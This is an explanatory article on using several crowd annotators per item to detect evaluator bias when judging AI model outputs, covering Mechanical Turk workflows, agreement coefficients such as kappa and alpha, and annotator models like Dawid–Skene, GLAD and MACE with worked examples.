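# Crowd-sourced annotation of AI model outputs: using several annotators per item to detect evaluator bias

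## Background: how crowd workers judge model outputs

Crowd-sourced annotation is the practice of hiring many people over the internet, usually for a small payment per task, to label or judge material. In AI development, the material is often a model's output, such as a chatbot's answer or a summary. An annotator is a person who judges the material, and an item is what they judge, usually one output or a pair of outputs. For about two decades, the best-known place to hire annotators was Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It closed on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs*. Developers and researchers also hire through other platforms, such as Prolific.

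Crowd-sourcing projects often send each item to several annotators, because a combined judgement tends to be more reliable than a single one and because disagreements may reveal something about the annotators themselves. Amazon gave its customers both reasons, saying that several workers on one task would allow them to "check for quality or identify biases in subjective questions". How well this method identifies bias depends a great deal on the kind of bias.

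Developers pay people for these judgements because open-ended tasks have no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but a request for advice about a quarrel with a friend has many good replies. Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these scores need such a reference and match human judgement poorly. Language models can also act as judges and are cheap, but somebody first has to check their verdicts against human ones. In its September 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work for crowd workers.

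A judgement usually takes one of three forms. In the simplest, the annotator puts the output in a category, such as "safe" or "unsafe". In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators marked each model turn in a conversation as reasonable or unreasonable. The researchers had tried finer scales and side-by-side comparisons in a pilot. They concluded that people mostly treat reasonableness as yes-or-no, so forcing them to compare two reasonable turns adds noise.

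The second form is a score on a scale. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), annotators from Prolific scored the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 prompts had 15 responses, and 25 annotators scored each response, for a total of 18,750 scores.

In the third method, workers choose between two outputs. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic showed crowd workers two replies and asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one. When the workers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful reply. The researchers then used these choices to train the assistant.

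Each form of judgment allows a different bias. An annotator who sorts outputs into categories may label them "unsafe" more readily than most, one who gives scores may score everything low, and one who chooses between outputs may favour whichever comes first.

### A job on Mechanical Turk

*TuringAdvice* (2020) gives a good example of a Mechanical Turk job. In each round, the researchers took 200 recent Reddit posts describing a problem and paired a model's advice with a human's for each post. A worker read the post and both pieces of advice, chose the more helpful one, and labelled the other slightly helpful, not helpful or dangerous. The job therefore combined a pairwise choice with a categorical label.

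Amazon called the researchers the requester. A requester divided a project into small, self-contained units called Human Intelligence Tasks (HITs), each of which a worker could finish in a web browser. In an evaluation of model outputs, each HIT typically held one item. On Amazon's form, the requester entered a title and description, the reward, the time limit and the number of assignments, meaning how many workers should complete each HIT. With N items and K annotators per item, the requester bought N × K judgements. A worker could submit only one assignment per HIT, so five assignments came from five different worker accounts.

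Extra annotators were expensive. Amazon's *Pricing* page listed a fee of 20% of the reward, plus another 20% for HITs with ten or more assignments. At a hypothetical reward of 50 cents per assignment, labeling 200 items would have cost $600 with five annotators per item and $1,400 with ten. Amazon advised customers to choose the number of workers based on the task, since more workers could improve the labels on complex tasks but might make no difference on simple ones.

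By default, any active worker could take any HIT. Requesters could restrict access by setting qualifications, which Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* describes. These could cover a worker's country, the number of HITs that requesters had approved, or the share of the worker's submissions that had been approved. Amazon also awarded a "Masters" qualification for a long record of good work, and it had a qualification for violent or sexual content that admitted only adults who had agreed to see such material. Requesters could add their own tests, and *TuringAdvice* used a qualification exam. A 95% approval-rate threshold on its own let in every newcomer, because Amazon set the rate at 100% for anyone who had submitted fewer than 100 assignments to that requester.

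A worker who met the requirements accepted a HIT, which started a timer, then followed the instructions and submitted an answer. The requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject it. Approval released the payment and came automatically if the requester did nothing. According to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, a requester could reject work that seemed wrong or incomplete, or that ignored the instructions. That rule is much harder to apply to a question like "which reply is more helpful?" than to one about the colour of a car in a photograph. With the first kind of question, a worker who wants to be paid has some reason to guess what answer the requester expects and give it.

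At the end the requester had a table with a row for every item and a column for every worker. Most cells were empty, because each worker did only some of the HITs. But workers could go straight from one HIT to another of the same kind, so a single column might hold many judgements. This repetition makes it possible to study individual annotators.

### Why annotators disagree

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get rid of a hangover. The reply is friendly and fluent, opens with a joke about the user's drinking, and recommends a painkiller at a dose well above the safe daily limit. Five annotators score it from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). Ana gives it 5, Ben 4, Carla 1, and Dina and Emre 3 each. The mean is 3.2, but a pharmacist would have given it 1.

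Carla liked the reply as much as Ana did, but she was tired and clicked the wrong end of the scale. Her mistake is an example of random error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random error as unsystematic variation, which adds noise to the labels without consistently pushing them in one direction.

Ben also liked the reply, but he never gives a 5, and he scores everything about a point lower than other people do. This kind of individual bias is called severity.

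Dina and Emre abstain from alcohol for religious reasons, and the joke put them off. Here two groups read the same text differently, and neither is obviously mistaken. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates annotation errors from cases like this one, in which different labels for the same item can all be valid.

Finally, none of the five knows the safe dose, so all of them overrate the reply. This is a shared error. (Carla's slip happens to be the only correct score of the five. A requester who discarded the odd one out would have discarded the right answer.)

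A simple equation shows which of these a requester can hope to detect. Write annotator $j$'s score on item $i$ as

$$x_{ij} = q_i + s_i + g_{ij} + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the score that the item deserves, $s_i$ the error that everyone shares on it, $g_{ij}$ the deviation that the annotator has in common with his or her group, $b_j$ the individual bias and $e_{ij}$ the random error. Ana's score is 1 + 4 = 5. Ben's is 1 + 4 − 1 = 4, Dina's and Emre's are 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, and Carla's is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1.

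From one item the requester cannot tell any of this. Ben, Carla, Dina and Emre all simply scored lower than Ana. With fifty more items, the picture changes:

- Carla's slip does not recur in any pattern. If random errors are independent, the mean of K annotators carries only 1/K of their variance.
- Ben's one-point gap recurs on item after item, so comparing him with others who scored the same items exposes it.
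- Dina's and Emre's gap recurs on items that joke about alcohol. The requester can recognise it as a difference between groups only after recording who belongs to which group and hiring enough people from each.
- The shared error never shows. The terms $q_i$ and $s_i$ enter every score as the same sum, and a sixtieth annotator who also does not know the dose will make the same mistake as the first five.

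To find the shared error, the requester needs evidence from outside the annotator pool, such as a pharmacist's opinion or a gold question (a test item with a known answer, mixed into the work). The same limit applies to individual bias, because the requester measures each annotator's severity, including Ben's, against the rest of the pool. If all the other annotators were a point too generous, they would look unbiased and an accurate annotator would look severe.

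Real annotation data contain all four, and random error can be large. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. The survey also reports that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgements of toxicity, but that demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. A requester therefore cannot assume that two annotators disagree because of their backgrounds. It is also unsafe to keep every dissenting label as a valid perspective, because some dissent is carelessness. *NUTMEG* (2025) addresses this problem with a statistical model that estimates how competent each annotator is while preserving systematic differences between groups.

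### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually summarise this disagreement in one number before they look at individual annotators. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers can average it over all pairs.

The weakness of percentage agreement is that annotators can also agree by chance. Suppose two annotators never read the items and each independently press "safe" at random 90% of the time and "unsafe" otherwise. Both would press "safe" on 81% of items and both would press "unsafe" on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Two careful annotators who are each right on 90% of binary items, with independent errors, would have the same percentage agreement, because both would be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%.

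Agreement coefficients try to correct for this with the formula

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

For agreement coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) explains that Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label proportions. If one annotator says "unsafe" 30% of the time and the other 50%, they should both say it on 15% of items by chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the proportions in the pooled labels of all annotators. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) writes alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which for unordered categories has the same form as kappa. Cohen's kappa takes exactly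 two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. Alpha allows any number of annotators, missing labels, and scales on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1, so it suits the mostly empty tables that crowd work produces.

If half the items are safe and half unsafe, the two careful annotators both use each label half the time, so their chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Their kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

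If 95% of the items are safe instead, each annotator says "safe" on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of items and "unsafe" on 14%. Chance agreement rises to 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76, and kappa falls to about 0.25, even though both annotators are as accurate as before and still agree on 82% of items. Alpha falls in the same way because the two annotators have identical label proportions.

In practice, annotators often show high raw agreement but low kappa, and the gap is sometimes very large. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked a set of annotations and agreed on 92.6% of labels, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly all the labels were "correct". In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97.05% of the time on one measure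 of conversation quality, but kappa was −0.01.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such numbers. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares AI judges with a human consensus on replies to users who show signs of psychosis, and prefers kappa because it is supposed to be robust to unbalanced classes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha. It warns that skewed labels, which are common in safety evaluation, can deflate both statistics, and the arithmetic above supports this.

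Still, the low kappa partly reflects a real problem. If 50 of 1,000 items are unsafe, each careful annotator flags 45 of them but also flags 95 safe items, so only about a third of the flags are correct. This matters a lot if the evaluation is meant to find unsafe outputs, and it isn't visible in the 82% agreement. Nor is it visible in Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, an alternative coefficient that treats all categories as equally likely and is 0.64 in both cases. It seems best to report raw agreement, a chance-corrected coefficient and the share of items in each class together.

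In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), three annotators from Prolific compared each pair of outputs, and the researchers kept the majority label. They described the agreement between annotators, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.525, as moderate. Terms like "moderate" and "substantial" deserve some caution because, as James notes, the thresholds behind them are not universally accepted.

Even a coefficient without these problems would describe the annotators only as a group. Suppose one annotator flags 300 of 1,000 outputs as unsafe, and a second flags the same 300 and 200 more. They agree on 80% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.60 and an alpha of 0.58. The first annotator may be missing 200 unsafe outputs, or the second may be overcautious. If they swapped all their labels, all three figures would stay the same, so no agreement coefficient can show which annotator is biased.

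High agreement does not prove accuracy either. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that annotators who share a bias agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and that two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would agree perfectly. To find each annotator's bias, a requester has to use the individual judgements to estimate each annotator's habits separately, for instance as a confusion matrix, which records how often the annotator gives each label to items of each true class.

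## Statistical theory: estimating each annotator's bias from repeated labels

A requester who knew the right answers could fill in each annotator's confusion matrix by counting, but requesters usually hire a crowd because nobody has those answers yet. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem in medicine, where several doctors took the same patient's history and their records differed. They showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the patient's true answers. In an AI evaluation, the annotators correspond to the doctors and the outputs to the patients. Researchers have since applied Dawid and Skene's model to astronomical images and bioinformatics algorithms, according to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which presents a software package for fitting it.

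The Dawid–Skene model has three parts:

- The class frequencies $\pi_c$ are the shares of items that belong to each class $c$, such as 10% unsafe and 90% safe.
- Each item $i$ has one true label, which nobody observes.
- Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix $\theta_j$. The entry $\theta_j(c,l)$ is the probability that this annotator gives the label $l$ to an item whose true class is $c$.

If $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave to item $i$, the probability of all the labels on that item is

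$$\sum_c \pi_c \prod_j \theta_j(c, y_{ij})$$

The product includes only the annotators who labelled the item, so the model can handle the mostly empty tables from crowd work. The documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistics, treats missing labels the same way. To fit the model, a researcher looks for the class frequencies and confusion matrices that make the observed labels most probable.

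### The EM algorithm on ten outputs

The requester knows neither the true labels nor the annotators' confusion matrices, but could easily estimate either one from the other. Counting each annotator's errors against the true labels would give the confusion matrices, and Bayes's rule would then use those matrices to give the probability of each true label. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

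Suppose three annotators label ten model outputs as safe or unsafe:

| Outputs | Farid | Grace | Hana | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 4–5 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 6–7 | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 8–9 | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 10 | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

The first guess at the true labels normally comes from the votes. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, start from the share of annotators who chose each label. A simpler starting point, used here, is to treat the majority labels as true for now.

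The M-step (maximisation) measures the annotators against the current guess. Write $p_i(c)$ for the current probability that item $i$ belongs to class $c$. Then

$$\pi_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(c), \qquad \theta_j(c,l) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} p_i(c)}{\sum_i p_i(c)}$$

where the sums in the second formula cover the items that annotator $j$ labelled. At the start every probability is 0 or 1, so this is plain counting. Four of the ten outputs are unsafe, which gives a frequency of 0.4. Farid flagged three of those four and none of the six safe ones. Grace flagged all four, but she also flagged two of the six safe outputs, a false-alarm rate of 1/3. Hana has the same rates as Grace, with her false alarms on different outputs.

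The E-step (expectation) then uses these matrices to revise the labels:

$$p_i(c) = \frac{\pi_c \prod_j \theta_j(c, y_{ij})}{\sum_{c'} \pi_{c'} \prod_j \theta_j(c', y_{ij})}$$

For output 10, the numerator is 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.100 if the output is unsafe and 0.6 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.067 if it is safe. The probability that it is unsafe is therefore 0.100 / 0.167 = 0.60. The other nine outputs keep their labels.

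In the next M-step, output 10 counts as 0.6 of an unsafe output and 0.4 of a safe one. The frequency of unsafe outputs falls to 0.36, Farid's detection rate rises to 3/3.6 = 0.83, and Grace's and Hana's false-alarm rates both rise to 2.4/6.4 = 0.375. The next E-step lowers the probability that output 10 is unsafe to 0.40, so "safe" is now more likely than the majority label, "unsafe". Further rounds lower the probability to 0.28, then 0.20, and eventually 0. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm in their abstract as "slow but sure", which fits this example quite well.

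The final estimate is that Farid makes no mistakes and that Grace and Hana each flag three of the seven safe outputs. Ten outputs are too few to make this estimate reliable, and Farid's perfect record on unsafe outputs is based on only three of them. Zeros in a confusion matrix are also a problem. If an annotator's matrix gives a label zero probability for some class, that label rules out the class, whatever the other annotators chose. Passonneau and Carpenter add a small fraction of a count to the cells to prevent such zeros.

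### When two votes lose to one

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the annotators' confusion matrices are already known. Class 1 makes up 20% of the items and class 2 the other 80%. Two annotators assign an item to class 1 and a third assigns it to class 2.

| Annotator | Chance of label 1 if the class is 1 | Chance of label 1 if the class is 2 | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
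| Second | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 |

For class 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For class 2, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of class 1 is 0.00975 / 0.08655, or about 0.11, even though two of the three annotators voted for it.

This is partly because class 2 is four times as common, but class 2 would still be more likely if the classes were equally common, with a probability of 0.096 / 0.14475, or about 0.66. The first annotator's vote multiplies the odds of class 1 by 0.75 / 0.40, a little under 2, and the second's by a little over 2, so together they multiply the odds by about 4. The third annotator's vote outweighs both because this annotator says "2" eight times as often on class 2 items as on class 1 items.

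### Spammers, biased annotators and adversaries

The confusion matrix also separates kinds of bad annotator that look alike on simpler measures. For binary labels it comes down to two numbers. Here, sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that the annotator flags, and specificity is the share of safe outputs that the annotator passes. Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, combine them into a spammer score:

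$$S = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)^2$$

The score is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for a spammer, whom they define as someone whose labels do not depend on the true class. The following four invented annotators work on outputs of which 10% are unsafe:

| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.64 |
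| Spammer who always says "safe" | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0 |
| Over-cautious | 0.98 | 0.60 | 64% | 0.34 |
| Adversary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.64 |

The spammer is as accurate as the careful annotator because most outputs are safe. But the two rows of the spammer's confusion matrix are identical, so each of the spammer's labels multiplies the probabilities of both classes by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged.

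The over-cautious annotator is much less accurate than the spammer but much more useful, because her bias does little harm once the requester knows which way she leans. When she says "unsafe", the odds that the output is unsafe rise by a factor of only 0.98 / 0.40, or about 2.5. When she says "safe", they fall by a factor of 0.60 / 0.02, or 30, which lowers the chance that the output is unsafe from 10% to about 0.4%. Giving her one fixed weight in a vote would ignore this difference between her labels, and Passonneau and Carpenter reject weighted voting for that reason.

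The adversary nearly always gives the wrong answer, so reversing his labels makes them match the careful annotator's, and the squared score is the same for both. In a simulation with ten good annotators, ten spammers and ten adversaries, Raykar and Yu's score ranked all ten spammers at the bottom and mixed the other twenty together. The score therefore measures how much information an annotator supplies, and the requester still has to look at the matrix to see how to use it. The score is also unreliable for an annotator who labelled only a few items, so Raykar and Yu rank annotators by the lower end of a confidence interval. Real adversaries may be rare, as Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of any in their data.

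*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used data from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players classify phrases, for instance by whether a phrase introduces something new to the text. Seven players had confessed to spamming. In the confusion matrix for one of them, the probability of answering "new" was at least 0.92 whatever the true class. The seven spammers had a median accuracy of 55% and ranged up to 74%, while 19 established good players ranged down to 59%. A cut-off on accuracy would therefore have accepted some spammers and rejected some good players.

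### Why two annotators are too few

In the earlier example, two annotators both flagged the same 300 of 1,000 outputs, and the second flagged 200 more. Their labels fit the model exactly if half of the outputs are unsafe and the first annotator misses 40% of the unsafe ones. They fit equally well if 30% are unsafe and the second annotator flags 200 of the 700 safe ones.

The problem is general, because with two annotators and binary labels the Dawid–Skene model has more unknowns than the data can determine. It has five unknowns: the frequency of the unsafe class, and a sensitivity and specificity for each annotator. The two annotators can produce four patterns on an item (both safe, both unsafe, and two kinds of disagreement), but the shares of these patterns add up to 1, so only three are independent. Labelling more outputs makes the estimates of these shares more precise but doesn't add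 any independent quantities.

Three annotators can produce eight label patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent equations for the seven unknowns. Suppose the first two annotators agreed that 300 outputs were unsafe and 500 were safe, and only the second flagged the other 200. A third annotator flags 90% of the agreed unsafe outputs and 10% of the agreed safe ones. If she also flags about 180 of the disputed 200, those outputs resemble the unsafe ones, and the first annotator has been missing them. If she flags about 20, the second annotator is overcautious. However, the seven equations do not always determine the unknowns. A spammer in her place would flag all three groups equally often, and those labels would not show which of the first two annotators was wrong.

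With three annotators, there are also no spare quantities for checking the model. Four annotators give 15 quantities for nine unknowns, and a poor fit to the remaining six would at least suggest that the model is wrong.

A researcher with only two annotators needs information beyond their labels to estimate each one's bias. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models as annotators to classify code comments. It started the EM algorithm from 400 human gold labels and used priors that favoured correct answers. This is sensible, but some of the information about the two annotators then comes from the gold labels and the priors.

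### The remaining assumptions

Even with enough annotators, two solutions fit the labels equally well. The second swaps "safe" and "unsafe" among the true labels and reverses every annotator's confusion matrix to match, so good annotators appear adversarial. To choose between them, the researcher has to assume that most annotators do better than chance, and starting the estimation from majority labels builds in this assumption. Paun and colleagues used a few gold items, about five per class, to make sure that the classes had the right names.

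The model also assumes that, given an item's true label, annotators make errors independently. Ana may miss more unsafe outputs than Ben, but Ben must be no more likely to miss the ones she missed than the ones she caught. This is probably the assumption that fails most often in AI evaluation.

The model fails when annotators share an error, as in the painkiller dose example. Its estimates then tend to count the shared mistake as the true answer and a pharmacist who knows better as prone to false alarms. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a real corpus in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-recognise names.

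Finally, each annotator has one confusion matrix for all items, as if every unsafe output were equally easy to spot. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, relax this assumption. Their model, GLAD, gives each annotator an ability $\alpha_j$ and each item an easiness $\beta_i$, and sets the probability of a correct label to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j \beta_i}}$$

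As an item gets harder, $\beta_i$ approaches 0 and every annotator's chance of being right approaches 50%. An annotator with negative ability is an adversary. In one simulation, half of the images were easy enough for everyone to label correctly, while on the hard half good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The simulation was designed to make difficulty matter, so a test on real labels is more informative. In one such test, twenty Mechanical Turk workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD matched two certified experts on 78% of the photographs and majority vote on 72%, a difference of ten photographs.

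*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that GLAD assumes symmetric errors. This is a serious drawback for detecting bias, because an annotator who flags too much and one who flags too little can end up with the same estimated ability, which doesn't show the direction of their bias.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) focuses on spam instead. As Paun and colleagues describe it, an annotator either gives the true label, with a probability called competence, or ignores the item and draws a label according to personal habits. The confessed spammer had a competence of 0 and a 99% probability of choosing "new". For binary labels, competence equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, the quantity that Raykar and Yu square. With four classes, MACE estimates four numbers per annotator where Dawid–Skene estimates twelve, which helps when annotators label few items.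 However, MACE cannot represent someone who reads every item carefully but confuses two particular classes.

### Tests on real labels

Passonneau and Carpenter tried the Dawid–Skene model on a difficult task. Workers on Mechanical Turk read sentences containing one of 45 common words, such as "help" or "date", and chose the word's sense from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Each word had about 1,000 sentences. They collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 workers, all with at least 20,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. They blocked five workers for very poor performance and later readmitted one, but kept the labels of all five in the analysis because the model could adjust for them.

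Trained students had earlier labelled sentences for the same words, and their Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.50 on 20 of the 45 words. The model nevertheless gave most of the crowd's sentences a confident label. For "ask", where the students' alpha was only 0.20, 83% of sentences had a label with at least 0.99 probability. The confusion matrices also showed individual workers' habits. Some workers overused the first listed sense of "help". When one of them chose it, the true sense was often the sixth, so her wrong answers were still evidence for the right one. The crowd labels cost $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

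The study shows that a dataset with low agreement can still be useful. It is weaker evidence that the labels were correct, because the 0.99 is the model's own estimate and assumes that workers' errors are independent. With 25 labels, the E-step multiplies 25 factors, so it easily reaches near-certainty even if many workers made the same mistake for the same reason. The students' labels matched the model's labels less often than they matched the crowd's most popular choice.

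Paun and colleagues provide a better test of accuracy, since they had gold labels. They compared six models and majority vote on four datasets, three of them from Mechanical Turk and the fourth from Phrase Detectives. The accuracies of majority vote and three of the models were as follows:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE | Hierarchical Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses (177 items) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
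| Order of events (462 items) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Whether one text follows from another (800 items) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Phrase Detectives (5,892 items) | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Majority vote was at least as accurate as the models on the first two datasets. The models helped most on Phrase Detectives, where a few good players worked alongside many poor ones, and Dawid–Skene removed half of majority vote's errors.

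The model could also identify accurate annotators without seeing the gold labels, which is more important for finding biased ones. On Phrase Detectives, the correlation between players' estimated and actual accuracy was 0.88 with Dawid–Skene and 0.77 when the researchers compared each player with the majority. On the text-inference dataset, the figures were 0.89 and 0.78.

The hierarchical version pulls each annotator's confusion matrix towards the pool's average, most strongly for workers with few labels. On the small word-sense dataset, it predicted unseen labels much better than the ordinary version, which had overfitted. It did worse on Phrase Detectives. Paun and colleagues suspect this is because the players formed two distinct populations and a single average described neither.

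### Ranking AI systems

Labels in an AI evaluation are often used to decide which system is best. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates Dawid–Skene confusion matrices but keeps the probability of each label instead of choosing one label per output. An output with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.6 points, and a system's score is the average over its outputs. The aim is rankings that change little when some annotators drop out.

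STABLEVAL gave somewhat more stable rankings on MT-Bench, a set of judgements of six chatbots by 65 human annotators. When the researchers repeatedly removed annotators at random, the standard deviation of a system's rank averaged 0.197 places with STABLEVAL, 0.223 with ordinary Dawid–Skene and 0.259 with majority vote. But with all annotators included, STABLEVAL and majority vote put the six systems in the same order. On a small medical dataset with only two annotators, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote (0.587 against 0.503), as expected from the counting argument.

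Bonagiri and colleagues write that their method, STABLEVAL, consistently has lower error than majority vote in simulations, but with three labels per output, the mean squared error of its system scores was 0.0057, compared with 0.0048 for majority vote and 0.0036 for Dawid–Skene. STABLEVAL became more accurate than majority vote at five labels. When 40% of the annotators were adversaries, its advantage over majority vote was clearer (0.0055 against 0.0084), though Dawid–Skene still had the lowest error, at 0.0035. Even then, majority vote ranked the systems correctly 98.8% of the time. A requester who only wants to rank clearly different systems may therefore gain little from modelling the annotators, but one who wants accurate scores or suspects bad annotators has more reason to do so.

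Estimating annotator bias takes more data when the labels are scores on a scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, each annotator's confusion matrix has 20 free entries, and with 50 items each cell gets two observations on average. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) tested this with panels of five language models as judges. On a benchmark of news summaries, Dawid–Skene's correlation with human scores was 0.514 with 50 items, slightly below the 0.518 of a plain average. With all 1,600 items, Dawid–Skene's correlation was higher, at 0.561 against 0.543, and two other benchmarks showed the same reversal.

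Ahn's own method uses the order of the scores: a 4 lies between a 3 and a 5. It describes each judge with five numbers instead of 20: one for how sharply the judge's scores separate good items from bad, and four thresholds for how good an item must be to earn each higher score. A severe judge has high thresholds. The method beat both alternatives at both sizes, with correlations of 0.545 and 0.568. The judges were AI models, so the exact figures may not carry over to people, but the shortage of data per cell would be the same.

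### Is there one true label?

All of these models assume that each item has one true label or one true level of quality, but many questions about model outputs do not obviously have one. In the hangover example, Dina and Emre had religious reasons for disliking the joke about drinking. If most of the pool enjoyed the joke, a Dawid–Skene model would treat Dina and Emre's lower scores as errors and then give their opinions less weight on similar items.

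The assumption is reasonable when a fact or a precise rule settles the question, even if annotators find the rule hard to apply. Such questions include whether a recommended dose exceeds the safe limit and whether a reply contains a person's home address.

Passonneau and Carpenter extend this to matters of convention, such as the meaning of words, where the truth comes from a community's consensus and no single member can be relied on to know it. In their own data, for 19% of the sentences with "meet", the students chose the sense of meeting a need while the crowd favoured satisfying a condition. A later version of WordNet dropped the sense the crowd favoured. The annotators had disagreed at least partly because the categories overlapped, a problem that a confusion matrix cannot correct.

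For questions of taste or values, the model can be badly misleading, because its confidence grows with the number of labels even when opinion stays divided. Suppose annotators have an estimated accuracy of 80%, the two classes are equally common, and 60% of people find an output offensive. If five annotators split three to two, the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.80. If 25 annotators split fifteen to ten, the probability is 4⁵ / (4⁵ + 1), or 0.999, even though 40% of people disagree.

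A probability near 0.5 means only that the model cannot identify the true label, so it is no better as a sign of legitimate disagreement. Removing supposed spammers can also distort the distribution of labels. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) finds this distortion after removing the annotators who score lowest on measures such as MACE's competence. For questions of this kind, a requester does better to report the split, or to use a model with a separate true label for each group, such as NUTMEG.

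## Simulation: how many annotators each item needs

A requester has to choose the number of annotators per item before seeing any labels. Formulas can guide the choice if the requester has a rough idea of how noisy the annotators are, and the requester can also use simulations to test a planned design on thousands of artificial datasets. With both methods, the recommended number depends heavily on assumptions about where errors come from.

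### Separating severity from quality

Without its terms for shared error and group differences, the earlier equation for a score has three parts:

$$x_{ij} = q_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

These are the item's quality, the annotator's individual bias (negative for a severe annotator) and random error.

Suppose a requester wants to compare two chatbots. Outputs 1 and 2 come from the first chatbot and outputs 5 and 6 from the second. Outputs 3 and 4 are extras that both annotators score.

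| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Ben | – | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first chatbot averages 4.5 and the second 3.5. But Ben scored both shared outputs a point lower than Ana did. If he is generally a point harsher, his 4 and 3 correspond to a 5 and a 4 from Ana, and the chatbots are equally good. With many annotators, a researcher makes the same correction by least squares, choosing the qualities and biases that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones.

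Two shared items are far too few in practice. If random error has a standard deviation of one point, the estimated gap between two annotators who share $m$ items has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/m}$, which is one point with two shared items and 0.2 points with fifty.

With no shared items, the requester cannot estimate the gap at all. Adding any number $c$ to Ben's bias and subtracting it from the quality of everything he scored leaves his scores unchanged:

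$$(q_i - c) + (b_j + c) = q_i + b_j$$

Ben may be severe or the second chatbot may be worse, and having each annotator rate a thousand more outputs would not show which. Linacre describes the same problem in *Juggling Judging Ambiguity*, with supervisors who rate only their own trainees. Linacre advises analysing the data twice, once as if the supervisors were equally strict and once as if the groups of trainees were equally able. The comparison often suggests that the groups are similar in ability and the supervisors differ in strictness.

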